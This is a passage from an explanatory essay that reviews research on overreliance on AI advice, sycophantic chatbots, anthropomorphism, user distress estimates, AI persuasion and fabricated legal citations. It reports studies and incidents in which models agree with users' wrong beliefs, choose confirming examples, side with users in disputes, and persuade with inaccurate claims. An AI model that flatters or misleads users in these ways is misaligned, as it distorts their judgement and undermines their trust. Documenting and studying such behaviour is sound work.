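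Shaw and Nave also examined how following the wrong advice related to trust in AI, fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and need for cognition (the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking). In the pooled data, each increase of one standard deviation in trust multiplied the odds of following wrong advice, rather than correcting it, by 4.4. The same increase in need for cognition multiplied the odds by 0.46, and in fluid intelligence by 0.37.

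These are correlations, and in the second experiment neither need for cognition nor fluid intelligence reliably predicted whether people followed the chatbot. Participants rated their trust after doing the puzzles, so a good experience with the chatbot may have raised it. People with high fluid intelligence may reject a wrong answer because they can solve the puzzle, not because they make more effort to check.

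### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave measured whether people gave right or wrong answers, but not whether they declined to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studies declining to answer, which it calls suspension of judgement. In five experiments, 3,132 people could answer or decline each of six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*.

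The researchers chose details that people rarely write about, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would usually get them wrong. In Study 1a, participants could ask the live model each question. In the later experiments, they saw one of three answers that the model had given earlier. In Studies 1b, 2 and 3, participants saw an answer only if they asked for it, while in Study 4 it appeared automatically, like an AI summary in a search engine.

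| Study | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

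In every experiment, people who had the AI almost never declined to answer. They answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so the AI must have replaced some right answers as well as some "I don't know" responses. Two of the AI's 18 recorded answers happened to match an answer the researchers accepted, so someone who copied all 18 would have scored about 11%. Participants who had the AI and no money at stake scored between 7% and 11%.

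Study 2 also asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, people without the AI averaged 29.6, close to the 28% of questions they got right. People with the AI averaged 75.9 and got 10% right.

In the versions with money at stake, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong answer lost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing. Artificial Analysis scores models by the same rule in its test of factual recall. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, answering earns an average of 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 cents. This is positive only when *p* is above 50%, so anyone less sure than that should decline.

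Marcoccia and colleagues report each person's share of right answers but do not state whether skipped questions count in the total, which affects any estimate of what participants earned. Skipped questions probably do count, because anyone who skipped all six would otherwise have no score, and almost nobody's score is missing. On that assumption, people in Study 2 who had money at stake and no AI answered 33% of the questions correctly and about 46% incorrectly, and lost an average of about 7 cents over the six questions. People with the AI answered about 81% incorrectly and lost about 38 cents, whereas anyone who skipped every question would have lost nothing.

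People without the AI also answered too often, since only about 42% of their answers were right. People with the AI wrongly believed that their answers were probably right, but given that belief, answering made sense under the payment rule. Their average confidence was 73.5, and at a 73.5% chance of being right, each answer would have earned 4.7 cents on average.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest instead that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. The results fit that explanation, but they could also mean that the threshold stays the same and the AI's answer raises people's confidence above it. If the threshold has dropped, the remedy is to remind people that they may decline; if their confidence is too high, it is to give them better information about how often the AI is wrong. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare people's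 confidence when they decline with and without AI, but people with AI declined so rarely that this would take a very large sample.

The researchers had also predicted in advance that money would make people decline questions more often, but that it would have less effect when the AI was available. The second part of this prediction failed, because the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant in Studies 2, 3 or 4. In Study 3, for example, money raised the share of declined questions by 9 percentage points without the AI and by 6 points with it.

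So the AI did not measurably reduce the effect of money. Money even had a larger relative effect on people with the AI, who declined to answer more than four times as often in Study 3 when money was at stake. But their rate rose only from 2% to 8%, still far below the 32% of people who had neither AI nor money at stake. People with money at stake also requested the AI's answer less often (in Study 3, on 4.5 of six questions instead of 5.3), and they got more questions right. The stakes were very small, and larger ones might have a larger effect.

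### Does following a wrong answer mean people have stopped thinking?

Shaw and Nave write that people who surrender "stop deliberative thinking altogether". An argument from the experiments to that conclusion needs four premises:

1. People who consulted a wrong AI mostly gave its answer.
2. They gave that answer because the AI had suggested it.
3. Anyone who examined the answer would have rejected it, so these people did not examine it.
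4. People who do not examine an answer have stopped thinking about the question.

That people mostly gave the AI's answer is well established for the puzzles. For the film questions, the scores suggest the same.

Whether the AI's suggestion caused those answers is less clear for the puzzles, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that comes easily to mind. Some people would have given it anyway. In the first experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all the puzzles, but people consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of them. If a chatbot that nobody consulted made no difference, the loss on the puzzles where they did consult it was 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points. People followed the wrong advice on about 80 in every 100 of those puzzles, so they would probably have got around 53 of the 80 wrong without any help. The film questions are better evidence on this point.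 Few people would guess unaided that Asenath, a character in *Joseph: King of Dreams*, has a pet capuchin monkey, as one of the recorded answers claimed. (She has a cat.)

It is also doubtful that people would have rejected the answers if they had examined them. People working alone answered the puzzles wrongly more than half the time, and a careful reader may find the chatbot's explanation convincing. Someone who has never seen a particular cartoon turtle cannot work out its colour by reflection and would have to look it up. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked answers up.

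There is some evidence that people examined the advice, since in Shaw and Nave's first experiment they rejected 20.2% of the chatbot's wrong answers but only 7.3% of its right ones. In the other two experiments, the difference was only 6 and 8 percentage points in the groups with no time limit, bonus or feedback. People with a 30-second limit rejected right advice slightly more often than wrong advice.

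The last premise may not hold, because people may have thought about the source instead of the answer. It is often reasonable to follow a source that is usually right, and both teams planted the errors deliberately. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong half the time, and nearly all of the recorded answers to the film questions were wrong. People's ordinary experience of chatbots would not have prepared them for error rates this high.

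Marcoccia and colleagues designed their experiments partly to meet this objection. They argue that people cannot have been delegating sensibly to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. This answers part of the objection by showing that people deferred when it harmed them and did not detect how bad the advice was, but deferring may still have been reasonable given what they knew. Participants saw only six questions and did not learn after each one whether they had been right. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the questions to three leading chatbots, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others, so it was not foolish for participants to expect good advice.

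A stronger test would tell participants beforehand that the AI gets most questions of this kind wrong. If they still copied its answers, that would be much harder to call reasonable. Shaw and Nave's third experiment comes closest, since participants got feedback that showed them the chatbot's errors as they went along. They rejected wrong advice far more often than people without feedback, which suggests that they were paying attention to how reliable the chatbot was. But they still followed wrong advice 58% of the time, and they had little chance to learn from only seven puzzles.

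Shaw and Nave's way of counting adds to the difficulty. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, the researchers classed following it as surrender and correcting it as offloading. In the pooled data, 73.2% of these cases counted as surrender and 19.7% as offloading, while in the remaining 7.1% people rejected the advice but still answered wrongly. Someone who worked through a faulty explanation and believed it would therefore count as having surrendered, while a person who ignored the advice and solved the whole puzzle alone would count as having offloaded, although they had not delegated any of the work. The count also leaves out people who accepted a right answer without thinking.

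The experiments therefore give good evidence that people can defer to an AI far more than the quality of its answers justifies, and that they become more confident when they do, but much weaker evidence that they have stopped thinking. The first finding may matter more for readiness, because a reviewer who approves a wrong dose does the same harm whether or not they thought hard about it. The remedy does depend on whether they thought, because urging people to think harder will do little for those who already have and who lack the information to see the mistake.

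### Confidence in the model and in oneself

People who follow an AI may be confident partly because of how models write, since firm wording can hide the low probability a model assigns to its answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's uncertainty is conveyed to the reader.

The researchers asked 301 people in the United States to read a model's answer to a question, with a short explanation, and estimate the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, a Google model, answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered short trivia questions. Most participants lacked the expertise to answer the multiple-choice questions, so they had to judge largely from the explanation. The researchers compared the estimates with whether the answer was right and with the model's internal confidence,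 calculated from its token probabilities.

Steyvers and colleagues define two gaps between a model and its reader. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely each one's confidence matches the actual accuracy of the answers. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. Someone can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. If a model is right 55% of the time, a reader who rates every answer as 55% likely to be right is well calibrated but cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

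People who read the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. The researchers then wrote prompts that produced nine kinds of explanation, combining three levels of expressed certainty with three lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Both gaps narrowed when the explanation's wording matched the model's internal confidence.

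This suggests that readers use expressions of doubt when a model provides them. A reader who doesn't realise that an answer is uncertain, when the model expressed no doubt, has not necessarily been careless. But Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across the full range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. More answers are right in everyday use, so the same level of trust would be closer to the models' actual accuracy. The models are also old now, so the size of the gaps may have changed.

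Using an AI can also affect how people judge their own performance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two preregistered studies by Fernandes and colleagues, in which 246 and 452 people solved logical reasoning problems like those in the American law school admission test. In the first study, people using an AI model scored about three points higher than a reference level but overestimated their own scores by about four points.

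That result shows that people who scored well with an AI's help still misjudged how well they had done. It does not prove that AI made them overconfident, because people often overestimate themselves without it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* offers a plausible explanation for the misjudgement. A novice with an AI can produce work that looks like an expert's, because the AI supplies part of the competence. People who judge their own ability by the quality of the finished work will then overrate themselves.

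Fernandes and colleagues also found that the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most, weakened or disappeared among people using AI. As a group, these people still overestimated their scores. The effect may have weakened because AI raised the lowest scores most, narrowing the gap between weak and strong performers. In that case, the change would not mean that anyone had become better at judging themselves.

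Accurate self-assessment matters most for people who cannot check an answer. If reading a clear answer had made the novice at the charity feel that he understood the tax rule, he might not have asked the accountant. Shaw and Nave's third experiment gives some reason for concern about this. People were somewhat more confident in individual answers with the chatbot than without it, and about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. Their confidence was still of some use, since they were more often right when they felt more confident, but it did not help them recognise when a particular piece of advice was bad.

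### What people report about their own thinking

Laboratory puzzles may not resemble work, so researchers have also surveyed workers. In 2025, Lee and colleagues, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, published a survey of 319 knowledge workers, people who mainly handle information in their jobs. The workers reported putting less cognitive effort into tasks when they used generative AI. Marcoccia and colleagues list the survey among studies of deskilling, but self-reported effort does not show whether the workers lost any skill.

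Reduced effort also does not show that people check less. A worker can sensibly save effort by letting a chatbot draft a routine letter and then reading it closely. Workers may also describe their habits as more careful than they are. The pilots with the false engine alert showed that people's accounts can differ greatly from their behaviour. Surveys are especially weak at detecting surrender, because people who adopt an AI's view without noticing cannot report it.

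One experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) measured effort task by task. The 498 participants did four tasks each and could ask a chatbot for help. A hidden timer recorded how long they took, and they rated their mental effort after each task. The paper concludes that people underestimate how often AI is used on simple tasks and overestimate how much it helps. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask workers how much effort AI has saved them.

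*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), which uses the same kind of effort rating, reports that AI reduced mental effort on 15 tasks and that people used the chatbot in very different ways. When summarising a satirical article, some participants wrote their own summary first and asked the chatbot to expand it, so they had done most of the work before they saw its answer. Counting only whether people consulted the chatbot would group these participants with those who handed over the whole task.

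Interviews can reveal things that these measurements miss. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students said they had stopped evaluating the information and code AI produced. When they got stuck, some relied on it more instead of repairing their own understanding. One student could not work out what was wrong with some AI output, so they asked a newer model. Its concise explanation solved the problem, but the student had no independent way to judge it. Another had used AI to build parts of a project they had never attempted before. When it began changing many things at once, the student found it difficult to know whether it was "on the right track".

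These accounts are closer to Shaw and Nave's definition of surrender than anything the puzzles measured, because the students describe their own thinking. The accounts cannot show how common the experience is, and students who remember it vividly may be more willing to talk about it. But they suggest that effort and knowledge are hard to separate over a long project. A student who skips one check may not understand enough to make the next, and may then have little choice but to ask the AI again.

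## Flattery, attachment and persuasion as pressures on judgement

A person who cannot check an answer has to decide whether to believe whoever gave it. In 2010 the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues described how people do this with one another and called it epistemic vigilance. Listeners judge whether a speaker knows the subject and means well, and whether the message makes sense and fits what they already believe. People practise these checks on one another all their lives, but the checks work less well on a language model.

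### Judging a speaker with nothing to lose

Fluent writing and success on other subjects are poor guides to a model's competence, and goodwill is even harder to judge. A friend who gives careless advice may lose the friendship, and a financial adviser may lose clients. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that AI systems don't have reputational concerns in the way people do. The company behind a chatbot does have a reputation, but one bad answer to one customer rarely damages it. Listeners also consider what a speaker stands to gain, and a salesman's commission gives them a reason to discount his praise for a product. If a chatbot's training favoured answers that users like, it will lean towards such answers whether or not they are true. Users can easily think it impartial, because it earns no commission that they can see and nothing on the screen reveals the bias.

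Checking for coherence often exposes a person who is bluffing, because they run out of answers after a few good questions. A model can generate a reply to every objection, however many are raised. Developers can also have a system draft many replies and send the most persuasive one. A user who keeps asking until they have no objections left may therefore end up with a coherent story, whether or not it is true. The check is weakest when the model builds on the user's assumptions, because its answer will fit what the user already believes. Knowledge of the subject still helps, since a pharmacist will probably notice a dose that contradicts what she knows about the drug.

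### How a model learns to agree

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. It can arise without anyone intending it. If the people whose ratings guide post-training score agreeable answers slightly higher on average, the model will learn to agree more often.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, suggest that sycophancy may also arise because a model treats a stated belief as a request for support, or continues a conversation in the direction the user has set. They cite experiments by Wang and colleagues in which a remark such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

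According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that unintentionally made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions that night. It began restoring the earlier version the next day.

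The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Before release, the new version did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. Those users were judging a model that flattered them, so their approval was poor evidence that its answers were good.

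This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and several things changed at once, so the episode does not prove that the ratings caused the sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That may help, but users can stay satisfied with a wrong answer for a long time.

### Why agreement stops being a second opinion

People often ask for a second opinion because they suspect they may be wrong. The opinion is useful only if the adviser is less likely to agree with them when they are wrong than when they are right.

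Suppose a tenant is 60% sure that his landlord has broken the law, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A lawyer would agree with him 80% of the time if he were right and 30% of the time if he were wrong. Her agreement multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and should raise his confidence to 80%. A sycophantic chatbot might agree 95% of the time if he were right and 90% of the time if he were wrong. Its agreement multiplies the odds by only about 1.06 and should raise his confidence to about 61%. If he gives the chatbot's agreement the same weight as the lawyer's, his confidence will rise to 80% when it should barely change.

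A sycophantic answer can mislead even if everything in it is true. Suppose a bookshop owner is 60% sure that rain keeps her customers away. Her takings would be below average on 80% of rainy days if she were right, and on 50% if rain made no difference, which is in fact the case. She gives a chatbot her sales records, tells it her theory and asks it to show her the takings for ten rainy days.

A random selection of ten days would contain about five bad days and five good ones. A bad day is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely if her theory is true, and a good day is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as likely. Together they multiply her odds by 1.6<sup>5</sup> × 0.4<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.11, so her confidence should fall to about 14%. But if the chatbot picks days that match her theory, eight of the ten will be bad, which multiplies her odds by 1.6<sup>8</sup> × 0.4<sup>2</sup>, or about 6.9, and her confidence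 rises to 91%.

She has done the sums correctly, and all ten days are real, but she wrongly assumes that the chatbot chose them without regard to her theory.

Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. A user has seen some evidence, *d*<sub>0</sub>, and tells the chatbot a hypothesis, *h\**, picking each hypothesis as often as the evidence makes it probable. The chatbot replies with an example, *d*<sub>1</sub>, of what one would expect to see if *h\** were true. The user treats the example as independent evidence. Averaged over many such conversations, the probability that users give to any hypothesis *h* does not change:

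E[*p*(*h* | *d*<sub>0</sub>, *d*<sub>1</sub>)] = *p*(*h* | *d*<sub>0</sub>)

Individual users become surer of the hypothesis they suggested as the examples accumulate. If the early evidence gives the truth a 30% chance, about 30 users in 100 will suggest it and become nearly certain of it, while the other 70 will become nearly certain of something false. If the examples came from reality instead, all 100 would move towards the truth. The users in this proof reason perfectly and have no wish to confirm their own ideas, so urging them to be less biased would not help.

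To test the idea, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people recruited online a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was only that all three numbers were even. Each participant used one of five versions of the chatbot.

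| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Showed numbers that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% | – |
| Showed numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ran the game with no further instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. Most people who saw random numbers also failed to find the rule, but their confidence fell sharply, as it should have. Praise seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples, since people who received praise found the rule at least as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot.

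The puzzle suits the theory unusually well because any sequence that fits a narrow guess, such as "even numbers that go up by two", also fits the true rule, so confirming examples can never expose the mistake. In other problems, confirming examples sometimes would expose it. The difference in how often people discovered the rule after seeing confirming or contradicting examples could also have been due to chance. Of the people who saw random numbers, 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming examples, which may have distorted the comparison.

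### Advice that takes the user's side

Unlike the number puzzle, many of the questions people bring to chatbots have no right answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models, given 11,587 prompts about personal matters, endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members decide who is at fault in a dispute. The members had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The Decoder describes a case from the study in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit said that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

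Except for the Reddit disputes, the endorsement rates count only answers that explicitly approved or disapproved. For general advice questions, a typical model gave 885 such answers out of 3,027. Models usually sided with the user when they took a position, but they often didn't take one.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight exchanges. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the hidden instructions that made the chatbot treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable"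 or as the opposite.

On a seven-point scale, people who received support rated themselves as more in the right than people who received criticism. The gap was 2.0 and 1.5 points in the imagined disputes and 1.0 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.5 and 1.0 points in the imagined disputes and 0.5 in the real ones. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. Yet people rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the same source again.

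Some obvious remedies did not reduce the replies' influence. People who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less than people who believed a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much. A machine-like tone did not weaken the effect either. Participants called the supportive chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one, and the more objective they thought a reply was, the more it influenced them.

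The experiments compared supportive replies with critical ones and had no neutral group, so criticism may account for much of the gap. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often read neutral replies as approval. Nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts, so some participants who felt more justified may have been right. The researchers also measured intentions on the day, not whether anyone later apologised. The preference for supportive replies is more worrying for readiness than the change in people's views, because it suggests that users will tend to choose an adviser who fails to correct them.

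### Treating a chatbot as a person

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that isn't human. People did this with computers long before modern AI. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot built by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, credited it with understanding and empathy because of superficial cues in its replies.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares responding to a chatbot as if it had a mind with seeing faces in clouds. Until recently only people could hold a long and varied conversation, so fluent language was good evidence of a mind. Freire and colleagues think that knowing a chatbot is a program may not be enough to stop people from responding this way. Designers can strengthen the impression of a mind by giving the chatbot a name, a voice or phrases about its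 own emotions.

Some users become attached to a chatbot, which can help them. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, cite studies in which companion chatbots supported isolated people and, in some documented cases, eased suicidal thoughts among students who had nobody else to talk to. They see the danger in how a relationship develops over many conversations, for example when a user comes to feel that anyone who disagrees with them does not care about them.

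Attachment could plausibly lead to overreliance, because people give a friend's advice the benefit of the doubt. The evidence for this is indirect. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a warm, human-like style did not make a reply more influential, which counts against the simplest version of the idea. But participants read only one reply or had only one conversation, and attachment takes longer to form.

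*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an agreeable AI with a neutral one and, in two of its studies, with one that challenges the user. If the conclusion in its title is right, users may also come to rely on a chatbot because talking to people has become less appealing, even if they trust the chatbot no more than before.

### What companies can see in their users' conversations

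Press reports have described users who lost touch with reality during long exchanges with a chatbot. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) cites the case of an app developer who came to believe they were living inside an AI simulation. Two AI companies have published estimates of how often signs of serious trouble appear.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that, in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indications of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Among 100 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 150,000 people. OpenAI wrote definitions of each problem, asked outside mental health experts to review them and searched real conversations for matches.

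Searching for something rare produces many false positives. Suppose that 1,000 in every million users are truly attached and the search finds 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users, it will add about 1,000 false positives, and the estimated rate will be 0.19% instead of the true 0.1%. OpenAI acknowledges the false positives, says that some people appear in more than one category, and warns that its estimates may change substantially.

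Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million interactions with its chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for patterns of what it calls disempowerment, including conversations that could distort a user's view of reality. It estimates that roughly one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for such distortion, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Conversations in which the distortion appeared to have happened were rarer. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Software development made up around 40% of use and carried very little risk, so the rate in personal conversations must be higher than the average.

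The two sets of figures are not comparable, because OpenAI counted people and Anthropic counted conversations. Neither can show that a chatbot caused anyone's distress. People who are already lonely or unwell may turn to a chatbot more often, and neither company compared its users with similar people who did not use one. Anthropic found that signs of vulnerability and the potential for disempowerment tended to go together, but this may be because vulnerable people raise riskier subjects. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and, ideally, vary at random how the chatbot responded to them.

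### When an AI argues a case

Sycophantic chatbots reinforce what users already believe, but chatbots can also change users' minds through argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a person or an AI arguing for it. The table shows how much further their views moved than those of people who chatted about a neutral topic.

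| Persuader | Preparation | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues and had about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, using transcripts and the AI itself | 9.7 |
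| AI models | Instructions to rely on information | About 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and could win prizes of up to £1,000. No individual persuader was reliably better than the AI. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

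The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the AI's checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far people's views moved, while the number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor. Slowing the AI down also gave people more time to think, so the experiment does not prove that the number of claims was the cause.

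Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A participant who doubted one claim in a message would have had to look it up while several more arrived.

Most of the AI's effect had faded five to ten months later, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people whom the researchers could re-survey. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants were also paid to have these conversations, and many people would ignore a stranger who wanted to discuss policy. But people who consult a chatbot every day start the conversation themselves and may return to it before the last effect has faded.

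Persuasion can help people, as when a doctor persuades a patient to accept a treatment that works or an AI argues someone out of a false belief. It threatens readiness when it works equally well for true and false claims. If a model could convince 40% of listeners of a true claim but only 10% of a false one, being convinced would be good evidence that the claim was true. If it could convince 40% in both cases, being convinced would be no evidence, however certain the listener felt.

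Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure these rates, since most policy proposals are not simply true or false. But in the conversations they studied, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. They conclude that if audiences cannot filter out false claims, accuracy will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy the models.

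### Four capacities that protect judgement

Under these pressures, readiness depends partly on capacities that have little to do with technical knowledge. One is tolerating uncertainty, or leaving a question open while the evidence is weak. A chatbot makes this harder because it can always supply an answer. In the number puzzle, people who saw random sequences mostly had to end the game without an answer, and those who admitted this judged their position more accurately than those who became surer of a wrong rule.

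Accepting disagreement means considering an objection on its merits even when it is unwelcome. Someone who can do this will not mark down an answer merely because it criticises them. Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants seem to have marked answers down for that reason.

People also need to notice their own emotional state. A woman who opens a chatbot after a row with her sister may think she wants advice when she really wants an ally. If she realises this, she can enjoy the sympathy without taking it as evidence that she was right. Sellick's idea of psychological readiness is much the same.

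Finally, people need to keep other sources of advice. A friend who knows both sisters may have heard the side of the story that the chatbot was not given. The novice at the charity was ready only because he could ask an accountant. People who stop consulting others may find it hard to start again when they need to.

These capacities are a reasonable inference from the experiments, but the experiments do not show that they protect anyone. Cheng and colleagues recorded people's personality and attitudes to AI, and found that supportive replies affected them regardless of these traits. Good habits may also not be enough. The bookshop owner could be calm, open to criticism and comfortable with doubt, and ten well-chosen rainy days could still mislead her. It would help her more to ask for all the rainy days, or not to mention her theory.

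### Vulnerable people or vulnerable situations

Rules to protect users often single out groups such as children, older people or people with a mental illness. Xu and colleagues object that such a list can never be complete and that it treats vulnerability as a permanent trait. A person who is coping well may no longer be after a diagnosis or a divorce. Xu and colleagues follow the philosopher Florencia Luna, who describes vulnerability as layers that circumstances add and remove.

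Xu and colleagues would therefore have developers look for vulnerable situations, which combine the user's condition, the conversation's subject, the relationship's emerging pattern and the product's design. A recently widowed man who talks to an agreeable chatbot every night and has stopped phoning his brother would be in such a situation, even if he belonged to no protected group.

The experiments give this view some support. Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible to sycophancy. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first two studies, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups, and somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points compared with 5.4). But an average effect in a group does not show that everyone in it is susceptible, since a few people may account for most of the effect. A modest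 change of opinion after a chat also does not show that anyone could develop a delusion.

OpenAI's weekly figures don't show which view is right about severe distress or attachment. If the same 0.15% of users showed heightened attachment every week, it would look like a characteristic of certain people. If the 0.15% were different people each week, about 8% of users would be affected over a year, and attachment would look more like a situation that many people pass through. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and OpenAI could help clarify this by reporting how often the same accounts reappear.

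Xu and colleagues would still use groups in some cases. With children, they worry most that a chatbot will shape what a child expects from relationships before the child can question it. This may leave no trace in the conversation, so the child's age is the only warning a developer has. For adults, the situational view fits better with a definition of readiness that depends on the task and setting as well as the person. Its drawback is that software has to search private conversations for signs of grief or loneliness, and it will sometimes misread them.

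## Checking as a shared task: colleagues, institutions and law

A group can be ready to check AI output that none of its members could check alone. Suppose an AI system recommends the standard dose of a drug for a hospital patient. The nurse knows that the patient has kidney disease, and the pharmacist knows that people with kidney disease need half that dose. They will catch the error if the nurse mentions the disease or the pharmacist asks about it.

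*Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) describes a group as socially resilient when its members can easily reach someone they trust to help or correct them.

A second reviewer doesn't always improve a check. Two reviewers who each independently catch 60% of errors will together catch 84%. But people tend to put in less effort when they share a task. If each reviewer relies on the other and catches only 35%, the pair will catch about 58%, slightly less than the 60% one careful reviewer would catch alone.

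### Fake citations in court filings

Courts provide unusually detailed records of failures in shared checking, because judges ask who did what and publish the answers. In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started the database *AI Hallucination Cases*. It mainly counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system invented, usually a citation of a case that does not exist.

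*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had found 2,334 decisions by 23 November 2026. The number per quarter fell during the year, from 462 to 435 to 376, which he largely credits to better models and tools. He doesn't think the total is large. The total is not an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings relied on AI or how many fake citations went unnoticed.

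Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who often have no colleague to ask. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Those cases are harder to explain, because lawyers have databases, colleagues and a professional duty to check.

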